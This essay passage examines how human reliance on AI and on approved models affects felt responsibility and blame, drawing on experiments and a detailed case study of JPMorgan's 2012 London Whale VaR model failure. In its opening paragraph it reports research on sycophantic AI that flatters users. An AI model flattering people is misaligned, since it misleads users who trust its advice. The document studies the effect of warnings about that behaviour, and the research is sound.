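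Inferring behaviour from trust is risky. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used 2,610 participants to test labels warning that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The two more specific warnings made people rate the system as slightly less objective and less trustworthy, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether professionals accept the same wrong advice from a model more often when told that the model has passed independent review. This is the most important gap in the experimental evidence. Without such a test, the claim that approval makes people defer to a model is an extrapolation from studies of unlabelled aids and surveys of trust. A good experiment would also measure how often people accept correct advice, since a label that prevented many needless overrides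 might be worth a few extra errors.

### When following the model is the better decision

People also reject good advice, particularly after they have seen its source fail. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite several studies in which people penalised algorithms more than humans for mistakes. They suggest that greater accountability could make this worse, because people who examine advice more critically pay more attention to its flaws. A signatory who expects hard questions might therefore reject a model that is better than the alternative. Tausch and colleagues found some reluctance to use AI even before anything had gone wrong. Their participants entrusted about €59,700 to the human adviser, more than to any version of the AI.

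*Perfection Not Required?* (2021) summarises research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who saw an automated system make errors came to distrust it unless they learned why it might make them. The explanation also made them rely on the system more when that reliance was unwarranted. A validator's list of a model's limitations might likewise stop a bank from abandoning a sound model after one bad quarter, or reassure people who were right to be worried.

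Deferring to a model is often the best policy, even for someone who knows it makes mistakes. Suppose a model judges 94 of every 100 loans correctly, a loan officer judges 84 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 20 loans, and the model will be right on about 15 of those. If the officer cannot tell which five the model got wrong, she should follow it every time. She will then approve some bad loans, but it would be unfair to call that automation bias.

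Deference looks worse in the flight simulator than it does for a loan officer, because the students had gauges that were never wrong. A loan officer has only a business plan, some accounts and an interview, and any of these may mislead her more often than the model does. She should override the model when she knows something important that it leaves out, such as the eviction notice or the validator's warning.

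### Students, pilots and signatories

The flight simulator participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and the investors in Tausch and colleagues' study were online volunteers with an imaginary inheritance. None of them would lose a job over a wrong answer. A signatory might, which should make her more careful, but she may also work for a business that profits from the approval, which would tend to make her less careful. These studies are therefore better evidence that a tendency exists than of how strong it would be in a bank.

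Experience does not remove the tendency, since pilots showed it too. Making people more accountable helped students but not pilots, so a remedy that works on students may fail with professionals. Laboratory experiments could also understate the problem. Cymek and colleagues point out that people who assume they are being watched are less likely to loaf, and a validator working alone on his tenth model of the year may not feel watched.

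Serious flaws are probably rarer in a bank's models than errors were in these experiments, where the flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events. People who search for rare targets tend to miss more of them. In Cymek's experiments, only a tenth of the images contained a target, and inspectors working alone missed about 60 per cent of the targets. A validator who has passed thirty sound models in a row may struggle to spot a flaw in the next one.

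The experiments fit some roles in a bank better than others. The flight simulator is closest to the loan officer's work, because she also responds to one recommendation after another with little time for each. The inspection tasks have something in common with validation, though finding a letter in a blurred image is much simpler than judging whether ten years of loan records are good enough. None of the experiments asked participants to do anything close to the approval committee's work, which is to read a report, argue about it with colleagues and vote on something that affects the bank's profits.

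## Experiments on felt responsibility and on blame

Someone may be blamed for an automated system's failure even though she checked it carefully, or may feel that the failure had nothing to do with her after a careless check. Psychologists study felt responsibility by asking people who have just done a task, and attributed blame by asking outsiders who have read about a failure. Researchers have mostly run the two kinds of experiment separately, with rather different results.

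### What overseers feel when an AI narrows their choices

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. Towards the end of each flight, the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or a strong wind, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always listed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for the others an AI greyed out all but four, two or one.

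In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with one permitted action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, who did not differ detectably from one another. A rough calculation from the published test statistic suggests that the number of options accounted for about a third of the variation in the ranked ratings, which is a lot for an experiment of this kind. People with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt they had known less, so their feelings roughly followed the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility.

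They also decided more accurately, but this was almost guaranteed because they could select only the right action in the first nine flights. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the other three groups, so the AI detectably improved decisions only when it left people no choice.

According to the abstract, how responsible people held the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. The results section also reports no change for the developer, but it reports a significant one for the AI between people with one option and people with six. This effect was small, at about 4 per cent of the variation by the same rough calculation, and the wording leaves its direction unclear. The direction matters because, if people with one option held the AI more responsible, some of the responsibility they no longer felt may have shifted to the machine rather than disappeared.

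Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so the people with one option, who felt less responsible, had the more accurate view, and their low ratings should not be read as shirking. They also had the clearest evidence that the AI had failed, since the only action it allowed had just crashed the drone. Someone with six options could suppose that she had picked the wrong one. Everyone gave these ratings after the crash, so we can infer little from them about how much care people took beforehand.

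*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other results from the same experiment. People with one option felt less autonomous than people with two or six, and this gap widened over the ten flights. They also found the work less meaningful, but enjoyed it about as much. If the gap in felt autonomy also widens over thousands of loans, a short experiment would underestimate it.

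### How far a restricted choice resembles an approved model

A bank that allows only approved models also narrows its employees' choices. This is most like the drone experiment when there is only one approved model and staff must follow its recommendations. The loan officer at the hypothetical bank can override the model, so she has two options. In the experiment, people with two options felt as responsible as people with six. It therefore gives little reason to think that model approval would make her feel less responsible unless the bank also took away her override.

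But her second option has to be a real one. *Don't blame me* warns designers against "pseudo-choices", alternatives that a person can formally select but that cannot help. For example, every participant could reject all the available actions, but doing so could not save the drone, and people did it in only about 50 of some 2,700 decisions. The loan officer's override was a better option, since refusing the baker would have kept him from losing his house, but she could not have known that his was the loan to refuse.

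Another difference from model review is that an AI removed the options one flight at a time and was right nine times in a row, whereas a committee approves a model once, on evidence that may go out of date. The experiment also provides very little evidence about signatories, because nobody had removed any of the committee's options when it considered the credit model.

### Whom observers blame when a person takes over from a machine

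Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, coined the term "fumble bias" for people's tendency to put most of the fault on a human who takes over from a machine. Avery asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read about 16 accidents in which a self-driving car had told its driver to take the wheel. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and every accident averaged below 28. Results were similar when the top of the scale named the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4). Another 35 people gave similar answers whether Avery asked them about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

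Some of these drivers probably deserved the blame. In several of the accidents, the driver had been at the wheel for half an hour or more and was by then in the same position as any other driver. But people also put most of the fault on drivers who had only moments to react, which looks like bias.

Avery's bail experiment is a better test and closer to a bank's situation. In it, 130 people read about a judge who followed an expert's recommendation and set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The defendant could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges fell through, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants were told the expert was an AI, and half that it was a person. In both versions the judge had to review the case and had the final say, though judges in that court rarely departed from the recommendation.

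On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the expert), the average rating was 37.6 when the expert was an AI and 46.8 when it was human. The second figure is not distinguishable from an even split. The judge had the same duties and did the same thing in both versions, so the judge's conduct cannot explain the difference. Avery thinks people look for somebody capable of a moral choice. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 17.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the human expert and 63.4 for the judge.

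If Avery is right, observers would blame a loan officer more for following a formula than for following a colleague's advice. Model review might then reduce the blame she receives, because a validator and a committee would have approved the formula, but only if observers knew about them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Avery presents the results as experimental support for the moral crumple zone, an idea Elish had based on accident cases. But Avery doubts Elish's suggestion that blaming the operator serves to protect the system, because ordinary readers have no reason to protect a car company. A simpler possibility is that people do not know how hard it is to take over from a machine. In a further study of 80 people, half also read that such handovers set the human up to fail. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the other half. Their answers also varied more, and Avery suggests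 that some may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in that position usually do badly.

A single scale divides the fault between two parties, so a low score could mean that people blamed the judge more or blamed the AI less. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) used separate ratings and found evidence that people blame the machine less. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the main driver had stayed on a fatal course and the second had failed to intervene, people blamed the human more than the machine. For exactly the same behavior, a machine in the main role received 68 points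 of blame out of 100 if another machine was monitoring it, but 57 if a human was.

This pattern held in all five studies, but its size varied. In the first two, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. In the fifth, a nationally representative US sample of 2,000 people read realistic newspaper articles, and the gap was 2.6 points. The tendency is probably real, but in the most realistic study it was too small to settle many disputes about who was at fault.

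### When the people who designed the system were also at fault

When something goes wrong, there are many more people to blame at a bank than in a car. *In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two experiments set in a more complicated setting, a hospital. An AI wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

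The first experiment had 260 participants. In one version the nurse had to authorise every decision, in another the nurse stepped in only when necessary, and in a third the system ran without the nurse. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions and very different, presumably much lower, in the third. The difference between authorising a decision and being able to stop it, which regulators and scholars emphasise, had little effect on these participants' ratings. A loan officer who only monitors automatic approvals might therefore be blamed as much as one who signs each loan.

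The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. A well-designed system responded to the considerations that the people in charge would have thought decisive, and at least one person answerable for its behaviour understood what it could and could not do. When the design did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse did not change. The effects on the IT staff and the board were fairly small, explaining about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation.

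In these results, people blamed the designers in addition to the nurse, which fits the view that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided up. Proof that a committee was careless may therefore not excuse a loan officer as she might expect, because observers may blame both. Blaming the nurse also seems unfair if the nurse could not have known about the flaw.

Avery's participants did seem to blame the judge less after reading about handovers. The two results may not conflict, because the average on Avery's scale would also move towards the middle if people blamed the AI more and the judge as much as before.

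### Whether following approved advice protects a doctor

Medical experiments come closer to testing whether an approved system protects its user from blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI with all the relevant regulatory approvals recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating implies less risk of liability.

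Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, not juries. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
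|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the second figure for German doctors as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

All four groups judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice, and so going against both the AI and normal practice. Accepting standard advice gave the doctor some protection, even though it harmed the patient in this story. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original pattern has lasted. It has in the United States, but the protection there is much weaker. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. For non-standard advice, the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.13, and the researchers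 treat accepting and rejecting it as equivalent. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the two samples may have differed in some other way.

Loan officers who accept a recommendation that fits ordinary lending practice can probably expect similar protection. Whether approval of the model adds to that protection is unknown. The AI had its approvals in every version of Tobia and colleagues' story, so the experiment could not test their effect.

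The committee's position is more like that of a radiologist who overrules AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent sided against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

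A validator's warning could do the same to a committee. Losses on floating-rate loans that might have looked like bad luck look like the result of a choice once the report is on file, and the extra blame is mostly deserved. This favours the clarification hypothesis, at least for people who overrule a reviewer. But the mock jurors saw only a case in which the warning was right. Signatories who expect to be judged this way have a reason to accept every restriction a validator proposes, including needless ones. If they do, borrowers who would have repaid will not get loans.

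Knowing the error rates made the jurors more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share who sided against the radiologist fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. A bank could similarly record how often its validators' warnings turn out to matter.

Procedure affects blame too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions of the case. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53 per cent thought so.

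Committee members who wrote down their own view of a model before opening the validator's report might benefit in the same way. This could be a good habit or mere self-protection, depending on whether the first reading ever changes anyone's mind. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the problem too. The loan officer's situation is closer to that case, because the model gave her no warning about the baker.

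There are hardly any real cases to compare with these mock verdicts. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

### Feeling less responsible and getting the blame anyway

Together, the experiments suggest that a person can stop feeling responsible for a decision while other people still blame her for it, but none of them shows both. Nobody asked outsiders to judge the drone overseers who had only one option, and outsiders might well have excused them, as they seem to have excused the nurse who had no part in the decision.

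The mismatch is most likely where someone has more power on paper than in practice. Suppose the bank lets loan officers override the model, but a manager reverses almost every override. After a few months, an officer will probably stop thinking of the decisions as hers. A journalist who later reads the bank's policy will see that it allowed the officer to refuse the baker, and may blame her.

Some professionals already expect to take the blame. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist thought that "it's still going to be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. But people can expect blame without feeling responsible. A loan officer who expects blame may document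 every step to protect herself while still believing that the model makes the decisions.

People can also feel responsible for something that was not their fault. The drone overseers with several options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, and a conscientious loan officer might feel guilty about the baker for years despite having a good excuse. The committee's members may feel uneasy about the warning they rejected, even if nobody outside the bank learns their names.

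### How to test this on signatories

None of these participants had approved a model. To test the question directly, researchers could recruit people who approve models for a living and give them all the same flawed credit model to accept, restrict or reject. One group would see only the developer's documents. A second would also see a report in which a validator found nothing wrong, and a third would instead see the documents with a report in which the validator warned about floating-rate loans. Everyone would rate their own responsibility when they signed off on their decision, and again after hearing that borrowers had defaulted. The first rating matters because people may change their view once they could be blamed for the defaults.

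Outsiders would then read each signatory's file and rate separately how much they blame the signatory, the validator, the developer and the bank. Comparing these ratings with the signatories' own ratings of felt responsibility for the same decisions would show whether review lowers felt responsibility more than it lowers blame. Some of the files should describe failures that no reader of the report could have foreseen. If outsiders blamed those signatories as much as the others, that would be evidence of a crumple zone.

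Recruiting enough signatories would be difficult. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Avery's two groups in the bail experiment, researchers would need about 95 signatories in each of three groups, or 285 in all. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited 387 doctors from four German hospitals and could use the answers of 248. Several large banks would have to take part, and even then the sample would be too small to detect an effect like the 2.6 points in Awad and Levine's national sample.

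## The JPMorgan trading loss of 2012

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. Its traders bought most of these contracts while the bank was measuring their risk with a model that its own reviewers had just approved.

The people involved in the JPMorgan loss had a great deal to lose, unlike participants in most experiments, and investigators could read their emails and listen to their phone calls. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected nearly 90,000 documents and held more than 50 interviews and briefings for *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), but four former employees directly involved in the trading lived abroad and declined to cooperate. The bank set up its own task force under Michael Cavanagh, a senior executive. Gandel's *JPMorgan's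 London Whale review* (2013) criticised the task force's report for being too lenient towards the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The task force had written that its views on Dimon were consistent with the conclusions he had reached himself. Its findings against the bank are more trustworthy than its views on Dimon, because it had no motive to exaggerate the bank's failings.

### A portfolio over its limit

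The derivatives belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders included Bruno Iksil, whom the press called the London Whale because his positions were large. The portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed on a chosen share of trading days. JPMorgan used 95 per cent, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be.

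On 16 January 2012 the portfolio took both the investment office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The office already had a replacement model under review, designed by Patrick Hagan, one of its own analysts. So the unit that the limit was meant to restrain had built the model that would be used to check its compliance. A case study by Forensic Legibility treats this as the central flaw, but what the model's validators did matters more. Businesses often build their own models, and SR 11-7, in force from April 2011, addressed the conflict of interest by calling for independent validation.

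The model reviewers worked under pressure. In a January email published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, one employee wrote of keeping "the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Another expected final approval the following Monday and added that "Limit issues should therefore cease". Staff also emailed senior managers to request a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, forecasting that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44 per cent to $57 million, and Dimon approved the request.

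In its slides, *CIO Task Force Update*, the bank acknowledged that management had raised the limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. While the reviewers were still deciding, senior managers had therefore already made a decision that assumed the model would pass. The reviewers could have refused, but the bank would then have had to cut its positions or find another reason for the higher limit. This does not prove that the reviewers gave in. The emails show only that the office pressed them, and they might have approved the model anyway.

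### What the reviewers approved

In a draft of its review, the Model Review Group noted that staff calculated VaR by hand on spreadsheets, which made the process "error prone". It told the investment office to re-examine its data, look for other sources, and check the data behind the calculation on days when dealers' prices differed widely from those of JPMorgan's investment bank. The same exhibit contains the words "Please go ahead with the implementation". The model took effect with the figures for 27 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the office had sold no positions.

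The reviewers also made automating data entry a condition of using the model, but the office never automated it and the model stayed in use. Senator Carl Levin, chair of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said that the bank had not funded the work despite several requests. Hagan entered each day's trading data himself, sometimes working past midnight. Peter Weiland, the office's head of market risk, knew that Hagan used spreadsheets and stayed late, but said he had not known the details. Ina Drew, who ran the office, said she had not known about the requirement at the time and that any such order would have gone to "Risk".

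The task force also found that the reviewers had required only limited backtesting and had not properly analysed the results they received. These were serious omissions, because backtesting compares a model's estimates with what the portfolio gained or lost on past days, and it is good at catching a VaR that is far too low. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct 95 per cent VaR on about 5 days in 100, but they exceed a VaR half that size on about 21. A few months of data would probably have been enough to show the difference.

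The bank told its regulators about the fall in VaR, and they did not object at the time. The OCC later told Senate investigators that the spreadsheets and formula errors were shocking and unacceptable. Ashley Bacon, the bank's acting chief risk officer, agreed and said a model that halved VaR overnight should have prompted a lot of questions.

### A sum in place of an average

The task force later found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. According to Forensic Legibility, a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the model's estimate of volatility, or how much prices move.

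The spreadsheet was meant to divide the change between an old rate and a new one by their average, but it divided by their sum. Suppose the rate rises from 0.8 to 1.2, a change of 0.4. Dividing by the average, 1.0, gives the correct answer of 40 per cent, while dividing by the sum, 2.0, gives 20 per cent. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halves every measured change, and so halves the volatility that the model estimates from those changes.

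The formula mistake may not explain the whole fall in VaR, even though it halved the volatility estimate and VaR fell by half too. The new model also valued the positions differently, which could have reduced VaR by itself. The bank dropped the model in May. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank then restated the office's first-quarter VaR as $129 million, up from $67 million. The $129 million figure came from the old model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the mistake. That would require rerunning the new model with the formula corrected.

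GlobalCapital also reports that the old and new methods both gave a VaR of $60 million for the first quarter of 2011. This does not show that the formula was correct, because the credit portfolio was so small at the time that even a large error in measuring it might barely have changed the total.

People have disputed whether the error was deliberate. It could have been an honest mistake, since one in the office's favour was much more likely to go uncorrected than one against it. If the formula had doubled VaR, the traders would have complained within days and someone would have checked the spreadsheet. Nobody in the office had the same reason to question a figure that ended its problems with the limit. Reviewers should therefore be most careful when checking results that please the model's users.

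### What Ina Drew relied on

Drew had worked at JPMorgan and its predecessors for over thirty years. She told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that her oversight had been undermined by the new VaR model, which understated the risk, and by some of the London staff, who mispriced positions and hid information from her. She called the model "one that I relied on very heavily to manage the position". She said that an independent group of well-trained PhDs had reviewed it for seven months, and that she was disappointed that it "was delivered to me in poor form".

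Some of this is a good excuse. If the spreadsheet mistake had been the only problem, Drew, who had 400 staff, would have been in much the same position as the loan officer who never saw the validator's report.

But she did not need a doctorate to see that her office's measured risk had halved overnight while its positions stayed the same. At the hearing she still did not know whether anyone had backtested the model, though she could have found out with one question. Hagan also worked in her division, and the reviewers had addressed their conditions to her office, so it is misleading to describe the model as something delivered to her.

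Drew answered several questions by pointing to Risk, but the separation between her business and its risk managers was weak. Bacon testified that the office's new chief risk officer now reported to him in practice as well as on paper, which implies that this had not been so before. According to the magazine CFO's summary of the task force's report, some of the office's risk managers had not felt independent enough to challenge it. An executive can rely much less on risk managers' checks if those managers depend on her.

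VaR was also only one of several warnings in the records that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published.

| Measure of risk | Warning in 2012 | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | Over the limit from 16 January | Raised the bank-wide limit for a time, then changed the model |
| Loss if credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for default risk, widen by 0.01 percentage points | Over the limit from 6 January, and at $59 million against a limit of $5 million by 19 April | Let the breach continue while planning a new limit |
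| Worst-case loss over a year | About $6 billion, in early March | Weiland wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", and the office disputed them |
| Loss in a stress scenario | Over the $1 billion limit for a second week in April | Had already stopped trading in late March |

Drew knew the portfolio had been over the credit-spread limit for months. She said risk staff had told her that the limit was not useful and that they were replacing it. She also said she had not known how large the breach was. Bank policy called for an annual review of the limit, but the limit had not changed since 2009.

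Weiland accepted at the hearing that the $6 billion estimate had been right, though one loss of about that size does not prove that a worst-case model is accurate. But the bank's quantitative researchers had traced the increase to $33 billion of new positions, which was a good reason to ask whether the new VaR was too low. In January the office welcomed a model that halved its measured risk, and in March it rejected results two or three times as high as earlier ones. Its reliance on the January model would look more like good faith if it had questioned both equally.

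Drew may also have helped weaken the checks she later lacked. After the OCC examined her office in 2010, it asked for better documentation of the office's decisions. According to an OCC email, she told an examiner that everyone knew what was going on and that the office hardly needed more limits, controls or reports. If so, some of her later ignorance resulted from her own choice. However, the email dates from May 2012, when the OCC had its own reasons to remember the bank as difficult.

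Drew told the senators, "Clearly, mistakes were made," and Bacon said that "reliance was erroneously placed" on the new model. Both used the agentless passive that Bandura described. Drew also said that she accepted responsibility for what had happened on her watch, though she denied being at fault for most of what went wrong. The day after the bank announced the losses, she told Dimon that she was resigning.

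### What the model did not cause

No model approval could excuse the mispricing. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the traders had valued their positions at the midpoint between buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices. In late January, as losses grew, they began using whichever end of that range made the losses look smaller. One trader called the resulting values "idiotic" on a recorded line. The traders' own spreadsheet showed more than $400 million in hidden losses after five days in March, and the total later passed $600 million.

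A second internal review also failed. On 10 May the bank's controller finished a special review and approved the office's pricing as consistent with industry practice. The bank restated its first-quarter earnings in July, after investigators had listened to the traders' calls. In January, the model reviewers had asked the office to check days on which dealers' prices and the investment bank's prices disagreed. If anyone had done so thoroughly, the mispricing might have been found earlier.

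Drew's account of being deceived is plausible, but a recorded call, probably from April, casts some doubt on it. She told Javier Martin-Artajo, the head of credit trading in London, that she would welcome recovering "a little bit of that mark" where appropriate. Levin took this as a hint to adjust the values. But Drew also mentioned "demonstrable data", so she may only have wanted him to correct prices that were too cautious.

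The breached limits are harder to separate from the model, because the office ended one breach by changing the model. On the day the new model took effect, VaR for the bank as a whole fell from about $161 million to $108 million, against a normal limit of $125 million. Dimon had been told of that breach, and it ended before the traders added another $40 billion of positions in March.

A correct VaR might not have stopped the traders, though it would at least have kept the question of whether to stop them in front of senior managers. The bank had already raised the VaR limit once, and it let the portfolio go more than ten times over the credit-spread limit without telling anyone to stop trading. It would quite possibly have tolerated a VaR breach too. The approved model made it easier to go on buying, but it was probably not the main cause of the loss, and there is no good way to estimate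 how much of the $6 billion it accounts for.

### Who paid for the loss

JPMorgan Chase reported to investors in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that it had replaced the senior managers responsible in the investment office and taken the "maximum" action to recover pay already awarded to those most immediately involved. The board wrote that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" as chief executive. It cut his pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, from $23 million the year before, and delayed a large award of options by up to 18 months. Dimon kept his job, and the bank made record profits of $21.3 billion in 2012.

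In August 2013 federal prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and a junior trader, Julien Grout, with hiding the losses. Iksil had agreed to cooperate, so they did not charge him. They dropped the case in July 2017, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony.

The company itself paid about $920 million to US and British regulators in September 2013, and another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator that October. In the September settlement, it admitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had broken the law. The SEC's order concerned weak controls over how the traders valued their positions, and senior managers' failure to keep the board's audit committee informed.

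The criminal charges therefore concerned the mispricing and had little to do with the model. Thomas Curry, the head of the OCC, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his agency had found unsafe practices in how the bank approved models and managed its VaR model, but the OCC's orders were against the bank. At the same hearing, Cavanagh said his task force held traders, their managers, risk managers and the bank's senior management responsible "to varying degrees". He did not mention the model reviewers separately.

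### Which hypothesis fits whom

Diffusion of responsibility fits best for the conditions that the reviewers attached to their approval. They addressed the conditions to the investment office, and the published summary of their action plan names no individual. Drew assumed that Risk would deal with such things, Weiland knew only roughly how the model ran, and Hagan, who knew exactly, could not pay to automate it. When Levin asked who should have sent certain reports to the OCC, Drew named the risk and finance departments. Levin replied, "Give us the names of people," but neither Drew nor Weiland could name anyone.

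Weiland's role had a similar weakness. He told the senators that his job was to enforce risk limits "in cooperation and partnership" with senior management, and that he did not decide alone how to respond to a breach. That might be sensible for a small breach, but it meant that he needed the agreement of the business he was supposed to restrain. Responsibility was partly diffused in his case, though he was also at fault for dismissing the $6 billion estimate so quickly.

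The written record made the reviewers' own responsibility easier to identify. Their draft shows that they knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model anyway, so they are open to blame for that and for the thin backtesting. Nothing in the draft suggests that they knew about the formula. Even so, the public blame went mostly to other people.

Drew's case fits clarification better than the crumple zone. She lost her job after a failure in a unit she controlled, and she had seen some of the warnings. The model's approval reduced her blame for the formula but not for failing to ask why measured risk had halved. Dimon approved the higher limit by email, which also left a clear record, but the board cut his pay because he was chief executive, without citing that approval.

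Levin directed his criticism at the bank and described Hagan as "stuck with" the manual work. Hagan had seemed the obvious candidate for a crumple zone because he designed the model, ran it by hand at night, and was the person closest to the mistake. Observers can evidently avoid putting the blame on the person closest to a mistake when they have the documents and several months to study them.

Iksil is a more convincing example of a crumple zone, though only a partial one. In January he wrote to his boss that the size of the positions was becoming "scary" and asked what he should do. Senator John McCain concluded that the traders' superiors knew well what they were doing. The public still knows the affair by Iksil's nickname. But he made the trades and helped price them, so he had far more control than a true crumple zone has, and the approved model had little to do with the blame he received.

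The supervisors' missed examinations are weaker evidence of diffused responsibility than they first appear. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised the group as a whole, planned examinations of the investment office in 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended one in 2009. None took place, and the New York Fed did not discuss the risks behind them with the OCC, which supervised the main bank. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, attributes this to competing priorities, poor planning controls and a reorganisation that lost staff who knew the office. It did not find that the New York Fed had held back because it expected the OCC to do the work. The Inspector General also could not say whether the examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses.

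## Credit ratings, Silicon Valley Bank and the Boeing 737 MAX

At JPMorgan, a separate group of the bank's employees approved the model. Approval can also come from an outside firm, the managers whose risks the model measures, or a manufacturer's staff acting for a regulator. Each of these arrangements has led to a well-documented failure.

| | Credit ratings before 2008 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 |
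|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covered | Mortgage securities, as very unlikely to default | An assumption about how long depositors would stay | An aircraft, including software that could push its nose down |
| Who gave it | Rating agencies, paid by the sellers | The bank's managers, with no recorded objection from supervisors | The US aviation regulator, partly through Boeing employees |
| Who relied on it | Investors, banks and regulators | The bank's committees and its supervisors | Airlines, pilots and foreign regulators |

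The Boeing crashes closely resemble the accidents from which the idea of the moral crumple zone comes.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and coolant drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily" on human error.

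The other accident was the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then misled them, because it stopped at very steep angles, when the computer rejected its own readings, and started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and insufficient training among the causes, along with the crew's responses. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

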